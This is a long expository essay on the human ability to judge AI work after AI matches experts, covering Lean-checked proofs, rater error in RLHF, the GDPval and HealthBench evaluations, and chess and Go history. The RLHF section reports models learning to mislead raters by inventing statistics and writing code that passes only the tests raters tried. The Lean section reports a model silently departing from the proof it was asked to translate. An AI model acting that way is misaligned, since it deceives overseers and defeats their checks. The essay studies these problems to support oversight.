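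Alpöge's release also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which help mathematicians count the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. The formal statements of these results were new, so they needed careful checking. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make the more general of the two false, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part exactly 0.

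Few important theorems have such short statements. Axiom Math's formal classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A wrong definition would probably have made such an intricate theorem false, and so impossible to prove. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Someone would have to check those lines before a proof of the formal statement could settle the problem.

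### How often formal statements are wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI systems write Lean statements that compile but mean something else. They asked several systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original.

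The best of the eight systems in the main comparison was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. It produced code that compiled for 198 of the statements, or 87.2%, but only 57.7% of the statements also passed the test of meaning. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed this test, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling. But rewriting a statement until the errors disappear can change its meaning, and nearly half of that improvement came from statements that failed the test of meaning.

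Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of the translations it had produced itself without tools. A closer review found real errors in 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations, or about 1% of everything they attempted. The true error rate is probably higher, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, and so partly checked its own work, and because nobody reviewed the accepted translations for errors. In human audits of earlier systems, about 4% of the accepted translations were wrong.

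A formal statement can also be correct but differ from the theorem in the paper. Buzzard counted 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with some Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 announces a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw Lean code beside the paper could easily have assumed it did.

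The same mismatch can occur on a small scale. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 of the site's written statements were stronger than what the files proved.

### A written proof that Lean did not check

Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof can differ from the argument people read. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) start with a school-level claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to translate that argument into Lean. The model instead returned a correct proof using the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it.

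They then compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs the first m + 5. The two arguments also add up different series. Their terms run over pairs of whole numbers and shrink roughly like 1/r³ in the paper and 1/r⁴ in Lean, where r is the distance from the origin. Any power above 2 gives a finite total, so the paper's version looks sound on this point too, but Lean's kernel did not check it. In a second example, on the effect of pressure, both the bound and the reasoning behind it differ between the paper and Lean.

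None of this casts doubt on the theorem that Lean checked. The weaker lemma was evidently strong enough, because the rest of the Lean proof compiled. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the lemmas in the written proof need the same scrutiny as those in any other paper, though they don't claim that the proof contains an error. This matters most to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative lemma elsewhere, since Lean has certified only a version with five.

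They also argue that no algorithm could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst possible texts and does not show how often a good model would fail on ordinary ones.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has similar mismatches. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers behind the human proof. The code follows the same broad strategy, but some of its intermediate results cover only the special cases it needs. None of the differences Asher investigated revealed a mathematical error in the code or the papers.

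### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Within days, volunteers began trying to shrink the Riemann proof. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that they first looked for code the final theorems never used, but could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version did not compile. Their analysis found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools it needs, including established theories that Mathlib lacked, which explains some of the length.

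On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a complete rewrite that he made with colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A second edition, for human readers, has about 300,000 lines and comes with explanations and a guide. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server. The compact edition takes one to two hours on a machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already installed.

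Rubinstein repeated his checks on the compact edition, and by 26 November six kernels had accepted it. The two releases use the same text for their theorems but different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found that some definitions behind the theorems had changed, and he had not formally checked that the old and new statements were equivalent. Each release has passed its own checks, so the changed definitions affect only whether the two prove exactly the same thing.

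Short code is not necessarily easy to understand, and written explanations have advanced more slowly. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. The hard part is showing that a certain sum over the primes stays below a limit throughout long stretches of numbers, however far out one looks. A zero of the zeta function with a real part above 1/2 would contradict that limit, so there are none. The function's symmetry then rules out zeros with a real part below 1/2, apart from the negative even numbers, because each would have a mirror image with a real part above 1/2.

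Rubinstein drafted a fuller guide with the help of several AI models, and it grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and the inequality from thirteen further assumptions, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code proves the hypothesis, but that does not show that each assumption is true as the guide words it. Any written account of this proof could differ from the code in the way OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper differs from its code.

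### Whether a proof needs readers

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues and use the result in other work, where a mistake would eventually cause trouble. The three concluded that formal proofs that computer programs work correctly could not earn the same trust, because they were so long and tedious that nobody would read them, explain them or build on them.

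*The future of mathematics* (2020), a post on Lipton's blog, observes that the argument has since reversed, and people now ask whether mathematics should become more like programming. His co-author Kenneth Regan, who did the chess research described earlier, suggested that a bug in Lean would probably be easier to catch than a mistake in one proof, because the bug would tend to show up repeatedly.

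The checking of the Riemann proof supports that answer. Dozens of people compiled the code, others wrote or adapted checkers, and experts examined the statement. This was also a social process, but people checked the tools and the twenty lines instead of the argument. Anyone can join in because the code and the checkers are public. The fastest check needs a machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

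But the older process also spread ideas, and on this point the objection from 1979 still holds. A mathematician who reads a proof closely enough to find its mistakes usually learns a method along the way, but running a checker does not teach one. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* counts understanding, as well as results, among the products of mathematics.

Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks three results by how well people had "digested" them. All three came with Lean proofs, so the ranking separates understanding from certainty. According to Tao, one proof is readable and shows that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down in finite time. A second, of a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside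 force acting on the fluid, is readable but unfinished. It takes a route that experts had expected, computing an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one lies nearby. Tao expected the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians at least have a human author to ask.

### The end of human understanding, for now

One date for the end of human understanding in mathematics is 20 November 2026, when the Riemann proof was released, about two months after AI reached parity in proving theorems. People could trust the theorem only because of an outside check. The date applies only to the most difficult results, since people could still read the Euler proof released the same day. Ten days later, Pagel (2026) wrote in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that no human had read the 17 million lines,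 and that few people, if any, fully understood the OpenAI results that came with Lean proofs.

The definition requires that nobody *can* follow the argument, even with tools, and two weeks is too short to establish that. The compact edition may already be short enough for a determined specialist to read. By Jay's rough conversion from lines of code to pages, it corresponds to a written proof of just under 1,300 pages, though that may be too low because compact code probably packs more mathematics into each line. Brian Conrad spent months reading Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft on the same hypothesis.

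Maier reports that Alpöge expects the argument to become massively simpler, while Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks it will take years to distil the ideas. AI models can speed up the work, as they did with Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's rewrite. A mathematician who relies on such an explanation will still have to check that it matches what Lean proved.

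## Expert work with no answer key: how well people grade it

Mathematicians can trust the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it, because the proof-checking program Lean has checked it. No such program exists for a consultant's report, a treatment plan, a contract or a proposal for an experiment. Events may eventually show whether the work was good, but that can take years, and often nobody goes back to look. In the meantime, developers have to train and test AI systems using the opinions of people, or of AI models that stand in for them.

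### How raters' mistakes get into a model

The usual way to train a model on people's opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because paying people to rate every answer would cost too much. They then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

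Suppose 5% of a model's answers to hard questions are right, 10% are wrong but convincing, and 85% are plainly wrong. Raters approve the first two kinds and reject the third. Training on these ratings removes the plainly wrong answers but doesn't favor right answers over convincing wrong ones. If those two kinds stay in the same proportion, raters will end up approving every answer, even though two-thirds are wrong.

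In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. One small model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own inputs. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the raters' mistakes before and after the models' training.

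| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but raters approved their work more often. In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The trained question-answering model invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the three to five tests a rater typically tried. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less, so the flawed reward was probably the cause.

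The models were weak by today's standards, and the raters were students and freelancers in a hurry. The reward for programs only imitated human raters, who tended to try a couple of simple tests. The experiment shows the mechanism, but the size of the effect could be quite different with a current model and a specialist who has several hours to check its work.

### GDPval: professionals compare the work

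*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used better-qualified graders and gave them more time. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a human's finished work with a model's, without labels showing which was which. Grading a task for the first time took an average of 109 minutes, while doing the work took 404.

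The comparison was not perfectly blind, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. A later conference poster for *GDPval* put the top model at roughly 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% in April 2026. Counting ties as wins favors the models, because a model that tied every comparison would score 100%. Still, graders preferred the professional's work to GPT‑5.5's in only 15.1% of comparisons. Models therefore overtook experienced professionals on these tasks between autumn 2025 and April 2026. Overtaking them is slightly easier than reaching parity, which would require matching the best people in each occupation.

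The tasks are also better defined and more self-contained than most jobs. For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores would not mean AI could automate whole digital professions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 had to work out more of the context, and its results got worse.

Later rankings are less useful for comparing models with people. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* does not report GDPval results. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but compares models with one another. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with an Elo rating of 1,866, nine points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full, and each rating had a margin of error of about 26 points. No professional has a rating on that scale, so, like the rating lists for chess engines, it does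 not show how models compare with people.

### What a 55% win rate means when graders agree 71% of the time

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict H as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two graders as

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

and got 71%. To see roughly how accurate such graders might be, ignore ties and suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better. If each grader independently picks it with probability c, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

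c² + (1 − c)² = 0.71

This gives c ≈ 0.82. If the model's work is really better on a share q of the tasks, then

win rate = q × c + (1 − q) × (1 − c)

and a win rate of 55% corresponds to q ≈ 0.58. Random mistakes pull the win rate toward 50%, so they hide part of a real lead. They also limit how high a score can go. A model that did better work every time would win only 82% of its comparisons with these graders. GPT-5.5's 84.9% includes ties, but it is already around that limit, and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI has described GDPval as close to saturated.

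Whether a 55% win rate is reliably above 50% depends on how many of the comparisons are independent. Each model in the 2025 study attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. If all of these were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 points, and 55% would be a clear lead. If the nine comparisons on each task always came out the same way, there would effectively be only 220, the margin would be almost 7 points, and the lead could be luck. The actual margin is somewhere between these two.

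More comparisons would not remove a bias that graders share. Suppose the model's work is better on exactly half the tasks, but its neat layout sways graders slightly. They pick the model's work 87% of the time when it is better, but the professional's work only 77% of the time when that is better. The model then wins 55% of comparisons, and two graders agree 71% of the time. Both figures are the same as before, even though the model has no real lead in this case.

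A bias of that size is plausible. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall score in 2025 and stood out for its formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its work. Most of the prompt's detail was about fonts, charts and cut-off text, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that graders may reward a good layout even when the content is no better. Layout is part of the job, and a client might reasonably pay for it, but it becomes a problem for oversight when it distracts the grader from a wrong number.

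A win rate also gives a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one the same weight. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings, including roughly 3% for catastrophic. The catastrophic category covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23% of the ratings, they judged GPT-5's work better than the professional's.

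### Doctors and lawyers with written criteria

One way to reduce disagreement is to ask narrower questions. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, doctors write criteria for a good answer, and a model grades answers against them. To check the model's grading, OpenAI asked doctors to judge whether answers met particular criteria, and the doctors still often disagreed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 doctors and cites 55% to 75% agreement between doctors.

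Only 2.4% of the variation came from some doctors being stricter than others, while 81.8% was specific to the case. Training doctors to be equally strict would therefore achieve little. Getting more opinions on each case might help more, if the case has a right answer for them to converge on.

AI graders already agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open model from Google, as a grader. Its agreement with individual doctors' labels was 0.698 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.672 for other doctors. But a grader that corrects a doctor's mistake loses marks on this test, so the result can't show that the model is a better judge of medicine than doctors are. Scores also depend on which model does the grading. When Gemma graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on one part of HealthBench, the score was 6.4 points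 lower than the one OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader.

Tests of legal work use similar lists. Burnham describes a test in which a model has to decide whether a data breach violated European privacy law, and loses a point if it doesn't discuss a particular clause of the client's contract. In Artificial Analysis' version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, three judges grade each document criterion by criterion. A document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it makes up something significant that isn't supported by the source documents.

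Such lists give open-ended work a partial answer key. They catch omissions and invented facts well, provided the person who wrote the list was right about what matters. A sound legal argument gets no credit if that person didn't think of it.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Unlike most advice, a research idea can be tested by carrying it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this for 43 ideas about language models, 19 written by experts and 24 by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Specialists had already scored the written proposals without knowing who wrote them. The team then assigned each idea at random to a researcher working in that topic, who spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

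| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored higher on every measure. Afterward they scored lower on every measure, although with only 43 projects that gap could be due to chance. The steeper fall in their scores was statistically significant. Scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward.

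The experts were guessing how experiments would turn out, which is hard whoever had the idea. Their average scores for the human ideas were close to the final scores on three of the four measures, but they overrated the effectiveness of the AI ideas by almost two points. That suggests the AI system was better at making ideas sound effective than at coming up with effective ones. The final scores were still opinions, though the reviewers had seen results and code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models may produce better ideas, more persuasive ones, or both.

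### Would doctors reject a better treatment?

Manheim worries about the opposite mistake, in which experts reject good work because it is beyond them. He thinks the problem is worse for treatment than for diagnosis. In his example of a cancer that only the program can see, a visible tumour may appear a year later, and anyone who checks the records will learn that the program was right. But if a program recommends an effective drug that the guidelines rule out for a particular patient, and the doctor prescribes the usual one instead, nobody finds out that the rejected drug would have worked. The program is then recorded as having made a dangerous suggestion.

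Wen's and Si's teams both found that people overrated AI work. This doesn't refute Manheim's argument, which applies only to models that are better than experts, because the models they tested were not. The 23% of ratings that favoured GPT-5's work when it had officially lost are closer to what he describes, but they show only that two experts disagreed, and either could have been right.

A randomised trial could test the argument. Half the patients would get the treatment the program recommended, the other half would get the treatment their doctors recommended, and researchers would count how many in each group recovered. Nobody would need to understand or agree with the program. Trials have overturned expert medical opinion before. In the 1980s, doctors were giving heart-attack survivors certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent sudden death. Late that decade, a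 large trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die.

Such a trial takes a lot of patients. If 10% die under their doctors' care and 8% would die under the program's, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As in poker, the result would show how well the whole strategy works but would not explain any single prescription.

Manheim's argument is too strong for treatment in general, because people can measure the results of superhuman treatment if they allow it. It holds up better for recommendations that look worst to doctors. An ethics board is unlikely to approve a trial of something its members think will harm patients, so the program's most surprising good ideas might never get a trial. A hospital could work up to them by testing small departures from normal practice first, but that would be slow. Manheim's example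 of self-driving cars has the same limit. Accident counts can show that the cars are safer than human drivers at legal speeds, but nobody finds out whether they would also be safer at much higher speeds, because people don't let them drive that fast.

### How close each kind of work is to the end of unaided judgment

People may never have been able to judge AI **research plans** well just by reading them. Experts' scores for ideas only weakly predicted how the experiments would turn out, even when the ideas came from a 2024 model. As with protein structures, people need experimental results to judge the plans.

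**Reports and other office work** by AI have only recently reached expert level. In 2025, pairs of professionals agreed well above chance about which piece of work was better, though they agreed most about the weakest models, whose faults were easier to see. Agreement is a poor measure of judgment at GPT-5.5's level, because two graders who each picked the model's work at random 85% of the time, without reading anything, would agree on 74.5% of pairs. To find out whether professionals can still judge this work, researchers would have to plant known errors in it and count how many the graders catch, as they would for code review, but GDPval did not do this.

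AI is further from expert level in some freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which people compare AI work on projects such as architecture and animation with what a paid professional delivered. Burnham recalls that one model, asked to draw the Superman logo, submitted an unrecognisable blob. Anyone can judge a failure like that, but the newest models complete substantially more of the projects, so graders have to make finer distinctions.

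It is harder to tell how well people grade **medical answers**. Doctors disagree about them a good deal, but HealthBench compares doctors only with each other, not with what happened to patients, so it can't show how often they are wrong. The legal benchmarks can't show how often lawyers are wrong either, because they score models against lawyers' criteria without testing the lawyers. A court ruling could eventually settle some of the legal questions, though most contracts never reach a court.

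## How long the windows lasted and what set their length

Chess and Go are the only two of the seven kinds of work covered so far where experts are known to have lost the ability to judge single outputs some time after parity. In poker and protein structure, experts probably lacked that ability before AI caught up with them. In programming, mathematics and office work, nobody has shown that experts have lost it. The table gives the dates for each field, followed by the time since parity. A dash means no date would make sense.

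| Field | Parity | End of unaided judgment | End of useful human help | End of human understanding | Main check now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 or 2006 | 2004–2023: 7–26 years after 1997, or 0–17 after 2006 | 2017–2023, if at all: 20–26 years after 1997, or 11–17 after 2006 | Not reached, except in some endgame tables | Stronger engines and game results |
| Go | March 2016 or May 2017 | January–October 2017: 10–19 months after March 2016, or at most 5 after May 2017 | Unknown in ordinary games; not reached by 2024 against ring attacks | Not reached | Games between programs, some of them trained to find weaknesses |
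| Poker (two-player limit) | 2008 | — (single plays were already too hard to judge) | Unknown | 2015, for exact betting frequencies: 7 years | Exploitability calculation |
| Protein structure (single proteins) | 2020 | — (people never could) | Unknown, perhaps by 2024 | — (nobody ever followed the predictions in detail) | Laboratory measurement, or confidence scores where nobody has measured |
| Programming contests | September 2025 to mid-2026 | Not tested | Not tested | Probably not reached | Hidden tests |
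| Mathematics (proving theorems) | September 2026 | Not reached for some single results; October 2026 for the number of results: 1 month | Unknown | November 2026 for the hardest result, perhaps only for now: 2 months | Lean, plus people who read the formal statements |
| Office tasks | Autumn 2025 to April 2026 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Professionals and AI graders |

The three ends can be far apart within one field, so a single figure for the length of the window in Go would mean little unless we specify which end we are measuring to.

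### Where the count starts

The length of the window depends just as much on which event counts as parity. In mathematics, the Riemann proof of 20 November 2026 came about 16 months after AI won gold at the July 2025 Olympiad, six months after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and a little over two months after the Navier–Stokes result that September.

September fits the definition of parity best, because the Olympiad compared AI with school students and the unit distance conjecture was only one problem. It is also the latest of the three dates, so it gives the shortest window. The 16-month figure still measures how long people had to prepare if they took the Olympiad as a warning.

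The choice of date for parity also matters in Go and chess. In chess, the gap between the two dates is longer than the shortest estimates of the window.

### The time AI took to cross the human range

AI took far longer to go from beginner to champion level than most of the windows lasted. AI Impacts estimates that this took about 49 years in chess, from 1957 to 2006, though the starting date comes from a graph with no stated source. Grace gives more than 30 years for Go. AI Impacts (2020) gives more than 30 years for draughts and about 20 for the video game StarCraft, where the endpoint was a high professional level. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) gives about two decades for backgammon.

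Image classification is the exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives a window of only three years for a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Five untrained people got a median of 81% right, and a program first beat that in 2012. The best human on record, the better of two annotators who had practised for the test, got 94.9% right, and a program beat that in 2015. But few people have trained at this task, so nobody knows how good a person could become.

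Chess is the opposite case. A reader's comment on Grace's article suggests that people may choose games like chess for competition because training makes such a large difference. If so, the human range is unusually wide, and a program needs a long time to cross it. The lower end of the range is also hard to measure. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that attempts to quantify the range for several tasks were abandoned, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

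The length of a window can't be predicted from any of these figures. While a program is still approaching expert level, the best people are better than it is and can judge its work. How long that takes depends on the gap in skill between a beginner and a champion, whereas the length of the window depends on what happens after the program reaches champion level. Go programs took more than 30 years to reach that level, and within about a year and a half of their doing so, professionals could no longer judge the programs' play unaided.

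Slow progress can continue without a sudden jump. Chess programs gained roughly 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006, rising from about 800 to 2902, and about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020.

### Cyborg periods

*Cyborg Periods* (2023), based mainly on ideas from the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, divides each field's history into three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI working together beat either alone. In the AI period, people contribute almost nothing or make the result worse.

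The cyborg period ends when human help stops being useful, but it can begin before parity. A program weaker than a grandmaster can still improve the grandmaster's results if it never overlooks a simple tactic. A cyborg period can therefore be much longer than the window.

One comment under the article proposes a test based on how best to spend $1,000 on a project. In the cyborg period, the best plan spends some of the money on people and some on AI, even if the price of either rises or falls tenfold. In the AI period, the best plan spends all of it on AI. The cyborg period can end earlier under this test than under the table's definition of useful human help, which compares a team with the same system working alone. When a reader objected that teams might still beat chess engines, the reply was that extra hardware could probably make up for whatever the person added.

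According to the same comment, a person can make a strong system worse by overruling it. Suppose a player disagrees with an engine on 1,000 moves and is right about one of them. Even if she always recognises that one, and wrongly trusts herself on only 1% of the others, she will overrule the engine correctly once and wrongly about ten times. A person can therefore help only if they know when their own advice is good, which gets harder as their good advice gets rarer.

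Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that the freestyle chess teams of 2005–2008 outperformed the best machines. Regan's measurements only partly support this, since the teams matched a later engine's moves more often but their errors were no smaller. Ozymandias (2019) adds in a forum history that amateurs did well enough in these tournaments to overturn the belief that grandmasters with good hardware were supreme. Some of the useful skill was evidently in managing engines, which may be why people could still help after they could no longer judge moves unaided.

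The decline of human help in correspondence chess was gradual. Jon Edwards blames neural-network engines, but figures from CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America, show draws becoming more common in world championship finals long before those engines were widespread:

| Final | Years | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 36% |
| 19th | 2004–2007 | 58% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
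| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |

The last figure is misleading because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. Among the other players, about 97% of games were draws. In the 30th final, only nine of 136 games had a winner, so people already had little room to make a visible difference. After winning the 32nd final, Edwards still saw a role for people. He told American Chess Magazine (2023) that he had contributed by finding an effective way to combine human reasoning with computing power, and that players must not let their own preferences lead them into inferior openings.

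People can help for longer when a system's abilities are uneven. Scott Alexander, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), suggests that computers may spend years near human level because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Chess programs had trouble with locked pawn positions, and Go programs with rings of stones, long after they reached parity with humans.

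### What might set the length of a window

**Speed of improvement** best explains why the window lasted longer in chess than in Go. Manheim points out that chess programs did not become wildly better than the best grandmasters for around a decade after Deep Blue. AlphaGo's rating rose from 3,739 to 5,185 in the 19 months after it reached parity, or about 900 points a year, nearly twenty times the rate in chess. If experts can follow a program until it is 500 points ahead of them, these rates would give them between 10 and 11 years in chess and less than seven months in Go. The Go ratings come from games between versions of one program, which may exaggerate the rise, but probably not by enough to eliminate the difference.

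Mathematics also fits the idea that fast progress can shorten a window, since AI went from an Olympiad gold medal to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. Poker and protein structure don't fit, because experts in both fields could not judge single outputs even at parity, although Polaris was only narrowly ahead of professionals in 2008 and the best scores for single proteins barely rose after 2020. Something other than fast progress must explain why some fields never had a window.

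**Slow feedback** may be part of the reason. People learn to judge by finding out when they were wrong. In protein structure, research planning and poker, reliable results arrive slowly, and experts judged poorly even before AI was clearly ahead.

Mathematics is the main counterexample to the idea that the delay before a result sets the length of the window. A proof has no later result to wait for, but mathematicians could judge proofs well by checking each step. Go is another counterexample, because its window was much shorter than that of chess even though a game of each produces a result about as quickly. Delay seems to affect whether experts can judge at all more than how long they can keep doing so.

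**Size of output** matters most in mathematics. Readers fell behind when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, and nobody could read 17 million lines of Lean. People need software even to find their way around that much code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (pengowray) uses a classifier to sort the proof's files by field of mathematics, but its labels match a language model's only about half the time.

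Large outputs cannot be the general explanation, because a Go move is a single stone and a poker bet is a single word. Games are hard to judge because each move has so many possible continuations. Shortening an output is also easier than making it understandable. A far shorter version of the Riemann proof appeared within days, but mathematicians still had to work out its ideas.

**Learning from the machine** could lengthen a window if people improve as fast as the system does. Chess fits this idea, since players studied with engines for decades and the window was long. Go players also learned quickly, but unaided judgment was already ending by the time this learning was under way. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of players' moves rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of the release of a free neural-network program in early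 2017. The gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years, and younger players improved most.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study with four grandmasters, distinguishes knowledge that people and a machine share from knowledge that only the machine has. Teaching makes more of the machine's knowledge shared, but if the machine is still improving, it may add new ideas faster than people learn the old ones. The clearest case of someone catching up is Walter Browne, who learned to beat a computer's defence in the queen-against-rook endgame. That computer already played the endgame perfectly, so it could not improve while he studied.

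**How the system learned** might matter too. Deep Blue evaluated positions using rules that people had written. In its second game against Kasparov in 1997, it built up an advantage and then denied him any counterplay. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, Kasparov was so astonished that he accused IBM of cheating. He was suspicious because he could see how good the play was. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, came to prefer moves that nobody had considered. But the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had first learned from human games, and commentators still could not tell who was winning.

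### Cases that someone could score

All these explanations rest on very few cases. Chess and Go are the only fields where anyone has measured how long after parity people could still judge AI output unaided, so almost any difference between the two games could appear to explain why one window was longer.

The fields are also not a random sample. *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, a post on the blog AGI Friday, argues that AI will beat people at any task with clear enough criteria for success. If so, AI reaches parity first in fields with clear scores, and these fill most of the table because AI has overtaken people there. A related problem, described in a comment on Alexander's essay, is that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both sides have a chance, so nobody organises one for compiling spreadsheets.

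Selecting fields with clear scores could bias the window lengths in either direction. A clear score lets developers train a system well past human level, which shortens the window, but it also shows people their mistakes, which could help them keep up. In a field without a score, such as legal advice, the window might be longer because AI improves more slowly, or it might close without anyone noticing.

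The end dates are also uncertain, because researchers inferred most of them afterwards from events that happened for other reasons. For unaided judgment in chess, the end could fall anywhere between a game in 2004 and a study in 2023, and nobody tested grandmasters regularly in between. Evidence about teams is patchy too. Ozymandias found only three sponsored tournaments worth mentioning in the decade after the freestyle series stopped in 2008. Human help may have become less useful during those years, or sponsors may have lost interest.

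The cases also share a cause, since neural networks produced the jump in Go, improved chess engines and made AlphaFold possible. Chess programs matched the best human players well before these methods matured, while Go programs did so because of them. If AlphaZero had been the first program to beat a world chess champion, the window in chess might have been as short as the one in Go.

### Whether the windows are getting shorter

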